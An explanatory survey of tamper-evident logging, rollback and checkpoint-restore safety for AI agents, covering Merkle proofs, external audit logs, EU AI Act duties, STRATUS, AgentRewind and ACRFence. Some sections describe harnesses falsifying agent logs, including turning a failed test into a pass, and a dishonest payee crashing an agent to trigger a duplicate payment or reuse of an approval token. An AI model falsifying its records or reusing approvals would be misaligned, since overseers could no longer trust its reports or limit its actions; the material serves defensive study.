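A hash chain is a slow way to check a single old entry, because the auditor has to work through everything between that entry and the latest hash. A Merkle tree shortens the work by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it looks like this:

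```
                  root
            /              \
        h1234              h5678
       /     \            /     \
     h12     h34        h56     h78
     / \     / \        / \     / \
    h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. Each higher hash is computed from the two directly below it, so *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and the root depends on all eight entries. Suppose an auditor has a trusted copy of the root and wants to check entry 3. The log's operator supplies the entry and the hashes *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈.

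1. The auditor hashes entry 3 to get *h*₃, and combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄.
2. Combining *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ gives *h*₁₂₃₄.
3. Combining *h*₁₂₃₄ with *h*₅₆₇₈ gives the root, which the auditor compares with the trusted copy.

If anyone had altered entry 3, the result would not match. This proof of inclusion lets the auditor check entry 3 without reading the other seven entries. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent log called PunkGo whose proofs take 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

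A tree's advantage over a hash chain grows with the size of the log. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach estimated in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million. Their tree needed 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

### Proving that the log has only grown

A root describes one version of a log, but a dishonest operator could keep two versions and show each auditor a different one. The operator could also rewrite the log from an earlier point. A consistency proof rules this out by showing that a later version contains the earlier one unchanged.

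Suppose the auditor saved the root, *h*₁₂₃₄, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the operator supplies *h*₅₆₇₈. If the saved root combined with *h*₅₆₇₈ gives the new root, the first four entries have not changed. The proof is longer when the old version does not fill exactly half of the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's example, a log grows from three entries to seven, and the proof takes five hashes.

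Someone still has to request these proofs, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry can change it without being caught. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start, that auditors compare the roots they have received, and that at least one auditor is honest.

Earlier work mostly assumed that the logging machine was honest until an intruder took it over. Logging that doesn't rely on this assumption became widely used through Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?* that it uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach describe. The current protocol, which Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, lets anyone audit the logs and look for certificates that an authority should not have issued.

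### How Flight Recorder combines these methods

Flight Recorder uses a hash chain for individual events and a Merkle tree for each batch.

1. The recorder intercepts a tool call and writes the event in a standard byte format, so the same event always has the same hash.
2. It stores the full content separately, encrypted if the operator wants selective disclosure. A short record goes into the hash chain, with the time, the tool's name, a hash of the content and a hash of the previous record.
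3. After 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root *M*ₜ and links the batch to the one before: *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).
4. It publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Storing a hash outside the operator's control in this way is called anchoring.

Each event has its own encryption key. The recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and the event keys from the batch key. If an auditor needs to read three events out of a thousand, the operator can hand over just those three keys, which don't reveal the others. The auditor decrypts each event and checks its hash against the published root. Without any keys, the auditor can still verify that a record has not changed, but cannot read the event's content. This protection depends on cooperation, since a court that obtained a batch key could decrypt every event in the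 batch.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the prototype on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, making each kind of change at ten positions.

| Change to the log | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

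The chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected them once the batch was complete. Two versions of a log can each be valid on their own, so only a comparison with the published root revealed the second version.

These percentages mostly confirm that the code implements the mathematics correctly. A Merkle tree alone would not stop a determined administrator, who could rebuild it along with the chain if nobody outside had a copy of the root. The prototype raised no false alarms.

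Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. It therefore adds about 27 microseconds to ordinary logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it adds about 48, but that is the total time. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also signs a blockchain transaction, although a production system could do this in the background. Either delay is small for a tool call that contacts another company's server.

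Publishing less often is cheaper but leaves recent entries exposed for longer. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite up to 100 seconds of history before the next anchor with batches of 100, or up to ten seconds with batches of ten. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 in batches of 100 and $22.95 in batches of ten on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain. On Ethereum itself, batches of 100 would cost $6,885. Anchoring cannot ensure that new entries are true after an intruder has taken over the machine.

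Structured entries also made the log easier to search. In one planted incident, a text search for the safety check that had examined a harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search on the policy field returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the incidents and queries themselves, so the example demonstrates the benefit but doesn't measure how much time real investigators would save.

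### Whether a log needs a blockchain

The choice of where to keep the latest hash depends on who might later dispute the log.

| Where the hash is kept | Whom an auditor has to trust | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own database | The operator | Debugging |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider and whoever controls its settings | Internal audits |
| A timestamp service or separately run log | The organisation that runs it | Companies that have agreed on it |
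| A public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Parties with no agreed intermediary |

Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents them from being changed or deleted for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider write-once storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for internal audits, and say that a timestamp service or separate log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. Brömme also treats these as alternatives to a blockchain. He adds that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator if the operator controls it.

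A blockchain's distinctive benefit is that two parties can settle a dispute without having chosen an intermediary beforehand. But they still need to know which published hashes belong to which recorder. Flight Recorder's operator has to announce this separately, for example in a signed statement. Otherwise the operator could run two recorders under different identities and later present whichever log suited it. The blockchain stores no evidence apart from the hashes, so if the operator loses the log's content or refuses to disclose it, the hash proves only that some log existed.

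PocketOS and Railway already had a business relationship, and companies in that position could name a timestamp service in their contract, so a blockchain would add little. A blockchain makes more sense when agents from many unrelated companies deal with one another and have no timestamp service they all trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives, so there is no measured advantage to justify the added complexity.

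### A valid chain can still be incomplete

None of these methods can reveal an event that never entered the log. If the agent acts through a tool that bypasses Flight Recorder, or the recorder drops an event before storing it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of the system's goals.

Zhao proves that an auditor cannot fix this by examining the same log more carefully. An agent might send two emails, both with approval. Or it might send those two and a third without approval, leaving the third out of its log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases. Any rule that uses only this log must give the same result both times, so an auditor can never safely conclude from the log alone that every email had approval.

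In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log can be checked against an independent record from a mail gateway, which handles every external email and which the agent does not control. The log shows three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have sent it from the same account. This ambiguity is another reason to give agents their own identities. Zhao also points out that one confirmed email without approval disproves the firm's claim that a person approves them all, but proving the claim requires evidence about every email.

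Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the problem on aider, a working coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it exposed none of the falsehoods.

A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A program then compared the two logs, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions and entries found only in the harness's log as fabrications or alterations.

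The researchers knew in advance what was false in those runs. For a harder test, they fixed their comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5, then altered 66 of the resulting records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, and its check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the rules. On an earlier set of records, the comparison allowed only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance and wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because some harnesses save a final result that they never send to the model.

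Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sends several, the harness rejects the whole reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked some of the model's calls for this or a similar reason. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

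Reading a log carefully for signs of changes is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. In a test with 20 people, three readers judged each log, and the majority verdict caught 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The best AI reader caught about half of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones.

The outside log needs to cover actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the record of messages contained the false result too. The separate record of programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The operator could still falsify the outside log, but the model's provider keeps its own copies of the messages. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched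 the log.

The payment company already keeps a list of refunds, which serves as a second record for the shop's support agent. A refund that appears only on that list suggests an omission from the agent's log, while one that appears only in the log either failed or never happened. A credential proxy can provide similar evidence for other services because every request that needs the secret passes through it, but it would miss actions that need no secret.

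### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

An agent's log may contain customers' names, messages and payment details, which the company may later have to delete. If each entry's hash covered its full text, the company could no longer verify an entry after deleting its text.

aiAuthZ avoids this by storing the sensitive text encrypted in separate fields. Each entry's hash covers the decision and a digest of the text (its hash), but not the encrypted text itself. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted fields and marks the entry as redacted, and it adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. The digest remains, so an auditor can recalculate the chain and see that, for example, the gateway refused a particular tool call at a certain time. The auditor can no longer read the message behind it.

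The remaining data may still identify someone. A digest of a long message reveals almost nothing, but anyone can check a digest of an email address against hashes of likely addresses. The operator can also recover a message if an old backup still contains the encrypted text and the gateway still has its master key.

Destroying an event's key would not be enough to erase the event, because Flight Recorder can derive the key again from the batch key. By the same logic, the batch key can be recovered while the master secret exists. To erase the event, the operator would also have to change how it stores these keys or delete the encrypted content. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether such erasure satisfies the EU's data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person.

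### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. This applies to providers, which develop the systems or sell them under their own name (Article 19), and to deployers, which use them (Article 26).

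These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The new dates are in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

| High-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III | Certain uses in employment, education, migration and essential services | December 2, 2027 |
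| Systems in products covered by Annex I | AI built into products under EU safety legislation | August 2, 2028 |

Zhao notes that whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under Annex III, while one that only refunds late parcels probably would not.

Article 12 does not require immutable logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe a blockchain or any other cryptographic protection against tampering, so an ordinary log can meet its recording requirement. Technical standards may require more. The AIMS draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but it is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Zhao argues that recording events under Article 12 does not establish whether an operator's claims about its agent are true, because the article does not specify which records would prove a claim or who should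 write them.

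## STRATUS undoes failed repairs to cloud systems

A log can help explain how an agent broke a system, but it cannot restore the system. Rollback matters most for agents that repair faults, because the system is already failing and a wrong repair can make it worse. For example, an agent might restart a healthy database or replace a faulty program with one that doesn't start.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud systems without human help and undo the repairs that fail. The systems run on Kubernetes, a widely used platform that starts, stops and connects the programs behind an online service. An operator describes the desired state, such as three running copies of a search program, and Kubernetes keeps making changes until the system matches it.

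### Four agents with different permissions

| Agent | Job | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that something has failed | Read only |
| Diagnosis | Find the faulty component and the cause | Read only |
| Mitigation | Plan a repair and carry it out | Read and write |
| Undo | Reverse a failed repair | Restore earlier states |

Ordinary code decides which agent runs next, so the models cannot change the order. The diagnosis agent cannot act on its own diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis can still mislead the mitigation agent.

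STRATUS also limits what the mitigation agent can do. It blocks some risky commands, such as deleting a namespace, which can hold everything that belongs to an application. It allows only one command at a time, because a program can check a single command much more easily than an arbitrary script. Where Kubernetes supports it, the agent starts with a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. STRATUS also blocks commands that wait for someone to type. Without these limits, 10.5% of the commands from the version that used GPT-4o would have hung.

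### Transactional non-regression

To decide whether a repair has made matters worse, Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system's state *s* as a weighted sum:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a promised response time), and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down.

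The mitigation agent carries out each repair as a transaction, which in databases is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get undone.

1. The agent records the current state as a checkpoint.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It compares the severity with the severity at the checkpoint. If μ(after) ≤ μ(before), STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

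Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional non-regression (TNR). In one of their examples, a service starts with a severity of 15, and the agent tries to update the service's program with three actions. It stops all running copies, switches to a new version and starts three copies. The new version is faulty, so severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Since 30 is more than 15, the undo agent reverses the three actions and severity returns to 15.

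With a working version, the same three actions raise severity from 15 to 22 and then lower it to 11, and STRATUS keeps the result. Checking severity after every action would have stopped this repair halfway.

No transaction can end with a higher severity than it started with, so a series of repairs can never leave the system worse than the agents found it. That guarantee rests on three assumptions:

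- **One writer at a time.** A lock prevents two of STRATUS's agents from changing the system at once. It does not stop a human engineer or another program from doing so.
- **Exact undo.** The undo agent restores the checkpointed state completely.
- **Bounded transactions.** Each transaction has a maximum number of commands, which limits how much can go wrong before the next check.

The guarantee also applies only between transactions. In the example, customers could not use the service while all its copies were stopped, even though severity later returned to 15. TNR can react only to what the formula measures. If a repair deleted old customer records without setting off an alert, and the command rules did not catch the deletion, STRATUS would keep the repair.

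### Undoing actions in reverse order

Whenever the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS puts the action and the object's earlier state on a stack, a list from which the newest item comes off first. If the agent deletes a pod (a running copy of a program) and then changes a service's settings twice, the undo agent first restores the settings from before the second change, then those from before the first, and finally the pod. If it worked from oldest to newest, it would end by restoring the settings from between the two changes, leaving the first change in place.

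The undo agent reverses every action on the stack, whether or not it was a mistake. For this to work, STRATUS is meant to refuse any action it cannot undo, or to substitute one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, a form of soft deletion.

In one test, the databases of a hotel booking site could not start because their storage classes, the settings that tell Kubernetes how to provide disk space, were missing. STRATUS recreated one of them but specified the wrong storage provider. Kubernetes does not let anyone change the provider of an existing storage class, so leaving the faulty class in place would have blocked a later correction. The undo agent deleted it. On the second attempt, the mitigation agent created all six missing classes with the right provider, and the site recovered within a few minutes.

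The faulty storage class had apparently not raised the severity, so TNR would have let STRATUS keep it. But STRATUS undoes an attempt whenever the system still fails its health checks, and then tries again. The second attempt also unnecessarily restarted a working service, and STRATUS kept that change because the site passed the checks.

### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench, two benchmarks that emulate cloud failures. All the agents in this table used GPT-4o.

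| Benchmark | Agent | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | ReAct | 23.1% | 46 s | $0.11 |
| AIOpsLab | Flash | 38.5% | 154 s | $0.15 |
| AIOpsLab | The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 223 s | $0.21 |
| AIOpsLab | STRATUS | 69.2% | 812 s | $0.88 |
| ITBench | The benchmark's own agent | 9.2% | 252 s | Not reported |
| ITBench | STRATUS | 50.0% | 1,721 s | $6.11 |

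STRATUS takes longer largely because it can retry up to nine times. The researchers tested two reduced versions to separate the effect of retrying from that of undoing.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. It made no difference on ITBench, because in eight problems STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the failed pods, which leaves little to undo. Restarting worked because the benchmark's fault injector did not recognise the restarted pods. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as wrong settings, so the 50% success rate is probably too optimistic.

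The AIOpsLab result is more informative, but it comes from only 13 problems. It also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. STRATUS solved 69.2% of the problems at a temperature of zero, but between 33.3% and 56.4% at the four higher settings tested. The researchers found that undo helps agents solve problems, but they did not report how often a failed repair would have left the system worse, so the result does not show how much damage undo prevents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, notes that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

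### Which actions an agent can undo

Exact undo is possible only for some actions. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide agents' actions into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Harmless to repeat, because it changes nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
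| Compensable | No exact undo exists, but another action makes the outcome acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No action can make up for it at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Programmers usually use "idempotent" more broadly, for any action that has the same effect whether it runs once or several times. Setting a price to $40 is idempotent in that sense, although it changes the price.

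An action's class can depend on the circumstances. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, and a ticket may stop being refundable the day before departure. An operator who assigns each tool to a class in advance may therefore misclassify some actions.

Zhai and colleagues say that a better model or planner cannot remove the loss from a compensable action once the agent has taken it. Operators can reduce that loss by adding cancellation functions to tools or by leaving irreversible steps until last. The researchers also studied what an agent should do when a user changes the request partway through a task. Their method goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. In tests with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps.

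Refusing every action without a good undo, as STRATUS tries to do, can lower performance in other kinds of work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule on customer service agents. Their system rates how reversible a proposed action is, from 0 to 1, and blocks any action rated below 0.80. Average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of business. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. A shop's agent has to do some things it cannot fully reverse, such as paying refunds, so requiring approval for those actions is often better than banning them.

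### What remains after a software rollback

Rolling back an ordinary software release has similar limits. It does not recall emails that the faulty version sent, and it may not restore lost data. For example, if the shop deploys a new version of its order system that wrongly deletes the column of delivery notes from the database, returning to the old version may not bring the notes back.

The shop can redeploy the old code, but that code depends on a column that no longer exists. Restoring last night's backup brings back the notes but removes every order placed since.

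STRATUS works well with Kubernetes because much of what it changes is more like a software release than like data. It can restore a database server's earlier settings, but not necessarily the records that the server changed in the meantime. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that data inside applications and interactions with outside systems may need compensating actions instead.

A release also has one previous version to return to. But an agent may have changed a file, a database and a customer's account in the same task, and each change needs its own undo or compensating action.

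### Sagas and compensating actions

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise long tasks whose steps take effect one at a time. They called such a task a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ, and if step *T*ⱼ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

*C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, a basic saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on one another, so it can work out which ones a failure affects and replan only that part of the trip.

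In TNR, other agents see only the state before or after a transaction. A saga's steps are visible as they happen, so the Berlin hotel holds a room and may charge a cancellation fee. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the cancellation deadline has passed. Similarly, the shop can refund a wrong charge, but it may need the customer's agreement to recover a mistaken refund.

SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and completed steps outside the model, because models can lose track of such details during long tasks. Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems. In one, friends must collect people from an airport before a wedding, and a traffic accident disrupts the plan. The model DeepSeek R1 produced a schedule in which a driver left for the airport after already arriving there. SagaLLM used its record of earlier steps to handle the change correctly.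 These problems test planning, and no system had to cancel a real booking, so it remains unclear how well the compensating actions would work with live services.

### Restoring the agent's context along with its files

Rolling back the environment can confuse the agent, because its context, the text it works from, may still describe files that no longer exist. Erasing everything added to the context since the checkpoint solves that problem, but the agent may then repeat its mistake.

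*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's context and its workspace, the folder of files where it works. The system saves a checkpoint of both each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

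In one case, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were broken on purpose. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, and the tool overwrote the six files with valid ones. An agent without AgentRewind made the same mistake and created new broken files that did not match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task with the right setting.

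The main test was a set of 82 long engineering tasks that the researchers call MettleBench. They also removed parts of AgentRewind one at a time. All these results are for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the notes | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than no rewinding. If AgentRewind restores the context but not the files, the agent has to work with file changes that no longer appear in its history. In a separate test, the researchers started from 50 points where an agent had repeatedly failed. The agent then completed the task in 30% of cases with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

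MettleBench suits this kind of system. Its tasks involve many operations that the tools performing them cannot undo, such as deleting a database column. After each submission, an automated checker also identified the first requirement the agent had failed, and agents in ordinary use rarely get such clear feedback. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, scores improved less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

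STRATUS returns to the start of the failed attempt, while *SetupX* (2026) describes an agent that can go back through any number of saved snapshots. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that keeps the existing context and adds a notice of the rollback. Clearing the context can help even when there is no damage to repair. In one case in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the failed commands had changed nothing, and rolling back helped mainly by removing four dead ends from the agent's context.

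AgentRewind cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. When it restores a checkpoint, it reuses the logged results of earlier tool calls instead of running them again, but the agent may still repeat an outside action, such as a payment, in its new attempt.

### Rollback in research and in products

Rollback seems to be uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., June 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. It reports that this research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or deleting it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability." The survey covers only a selection of the literature.

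Rollback is more common in products. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined public evidence about 38 coding harnesses and other agent runtimes and found some documentation of rollback for 34 of them. For 15, the paper also found a report of someone using it in real work, but only one of those reports described a full recovery. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. The revert function in Kilo Code, another agent, undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

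These reports do not give a failure rate because most of the evidence comes from GitHub issues, which people usually file when something has gone wrong. The lack of compensating actions is clearer, as Hapuarachchi found none among the 38 products for effects an agent has already had on outside systems.

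## Restoring an agent can repeat a payment (ACRFence)

A compensating action can offset a payment only if someone knows the payment went through, and restoring an agent from a checkpoint can erase the agent's knowledge of it. The restore returns the agent's conversation, variables and files to an earlier moment but doesn't change the bank's records. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this mismatch can repeat a payment or bring back a permission the agent has already used, and proposes a safeguard of the same name.

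### How one transfer becomes two

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The model writes a transfer call with the reference number a1b2c3d4. The bank moves the money and confirms the transfer.
3. The agent asks Bob's service for a receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint. According to the restored conversation, the agent has yet to make the transfer.
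5. The model writes the call again, this time with the reference f9a8b7c6. The bank has no transfer with that reference, so it sends another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, but the agent's history shows only one transfer. A faulty service could cause this by accident, and a dishonest payee would profit from causing it deliberately.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B, a simulated bank that rejected repeated references, and a simulated payee whose service crashed the agent. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and runs without checkpoints produced none. The test shows that restoring can cause duplicates, but because it used only one model and one harness, it doesn't establish how often real agents make them.

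### Idempotency keys

Ordinary programs avoid paying twice after a timeout by resending the same order with the same identifier, called an idempotency key. In version 1 of its API, described in *Idempotent requests*, the payment company Stripe saves its reply to the first request with each key and handles later requests with that key as follows.

| Later request | Stripe's response |
|---|---|
| Same key, same details | The saved reply, with no second payment |
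| Same key, different details | An error |
| New key, same details | A new payment |
| Same key, after its removal from the system | A new payment |

Keys can disappear once they are at least 24 hours old, so an agent restored two days later might pay twice even with the right key.

The method can fail after a restore because the model writes the whole request again and may produce a different reference or timestamp, even at a temperature of zero. In the example, the bank received the same payment details with a new key.

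LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph, advises developers to make workflows deterministic and idempotent, and to put actions with outside effects into tasks whose results LangGraph saves. This helps with the parts of a workflow written as ordinary code. But LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that replaying from a checkpoint repeats the model calls and API requests that come after it, possibly with different results.

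The simplest fix is for the harness to create the key instead of the model, store it outside the state that gets restored, and attach it to the call. After a restore, the harness must then recognise the model's new call as the old transfer. This is easy if only the reference has changed, but harder if the model now sends two payments of $250.

### Permissions that come back

In the second example in *ACRFence*, a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a one-time token and uses it. Someone then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, which puts the token back in its context.

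Whether the token works again depends on the service that receives it. If the service checks only the signature and expiry date, the token still looks valid, and the agent might use it to delete Bob's data. In the researchers' test, both attempts to reuse a token succeeded against such a service, while a service that recorded used tokens refused every attempt. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows from the design, since using a token doesn't change its signature.

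An approval can also take effect more than once without any rewinding. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the action, although it had been approved only once. Khan fixed this with a reservation, like the one for agents that share a purchase limit. The reservation let one process go ahead and refused the others, even when they ran on two machines.

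### What agent frameworks promise

*ACRFence* collects reports of problems in 11 agent frameworks and products, including duplicate messages, repeated tool calls and double charges. The causes vary, and the reports don't show how common these problems are. They do suggest that developers cannot assume a framework will run each action only once.

*Rewind sessions for agents*, from Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), states this limit and says developers are responsible for restoring any outside systems. ADK keeps the undone requests in its log but no longer shows them to the model, so the log may contain proof of a payment that is missing from the model's context.

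Khan compared the documentation of three frameworks with their behaviour.

| Framework | What the documentation promises | What happened in tests |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Completed work will not run again | Completed steps with outside effects ran again |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed tasks keep their saved results | Recorded work ran again after a crash, though not after a pause for approval |
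| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Earlier work may run again, so developers must make that safe | Earlier work ran again |

A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another could introduce duplicate payments without seeing any error. Khan tested five frameworks and found that no two behaved alike.

### A record that survives the restore

ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools and keep its own record of every irreversible call, outside the checkpoint.

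| What the record contains | Why it matters after a restore |
|---|---|
| The session and branch | Separates a repeated call from work on another branch |
| The tool and its arguments | Shows what the agent did, and to whom |
| The result or error | Lets the agent receive the old reply without repeating the action |
| Details of the running process, its network use and its file access | Help to reconstruct the circumstances |
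| Any credential or approval used | Reveals an attempt to use it again |

After a restore, a language model compares each new irreversible call with this record. If only the reference or timestamp differs, ACRFence returns the saved reply, which shows that the agent has already paid Bob. If the recipient or amount differs, ACRFence blocks the call and requires an explicit decision to start a new branch. ACRFence also catches used tokens before they reach the service.

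The comparison adds a model call only after a restore, but ACRFence has to record irreversible calls all the time. The researchers had not fully built the system, so they had no figures for its delay, price or error rate. If the model mistakes a new payment for a repeat, the agent receives an old confirmation and Bob goes unpaid. If it mistakes a repeat for a new one, someone has to investigate and may approve a duplicate. An attacker could also word a request ambiguously.

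ACRFence uses a model so that nobody has to write comparison rules for every tool. For payments, though, an ordinary program that compares the recipient, amount and invoice number would probably be more reliable.

A workflow can also crash between taking an action and recording it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, interrupted 96 workflows between these two steps. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the workflow acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The researchers caused every interruption themselves, so these figures don't measure how often such crashes occur.

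Closing this gap requires support from the outside service. Before sending a payment request, the harness can record its intention to pay and an idempotency key, then add the result afterwards. If, after a restore, it finds a recorded intention to pay but no result, it can resend the same request with the same key or ask the bank whether the payment went through.

### Deciding whether a restore is safe

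ACRFence checks one call at a time. An August 2026 project with the same lead author checks whether a whole change to an agent's run is safe (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026, *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*). It also covers forks, which split a run into branches, and merges, which combine them.

In one example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L and merges that branch into the current run. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent could ask for approval again or buy from L as well.

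The checker needs a record with four parts:

- the structure of the task and the results it must still be able to reach
- which calls refer to the same action
- what the system has already authorised, and how far each call has got
- which rules apply to a call that overlaps with the change

Zheng and colleagues prove that leaving out any one of these makes some safe and unsafe cases look identical. ACRFence uses a model to work out the second part. The checker instead relies on links that trusted software registers, because the text of a call cannot show whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an old approval or needs a new one.

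Let *B*₀ be all the complete sequences of calls that finish the task and obey the policy. In each round, the checker keeps

*B*ᵢ₊₁ = {*y* ∈ *B*₀ : after every step of *y*, each result still possible can be completed by a sequence in *B*ᵢ}

where "after every step" includes the starting point. It repeats this until nothing changes. Any sequences left become the rules for the rest of the run. If none are left, the checker refuses the change and supplies a proof that no set of rules would make it safe.

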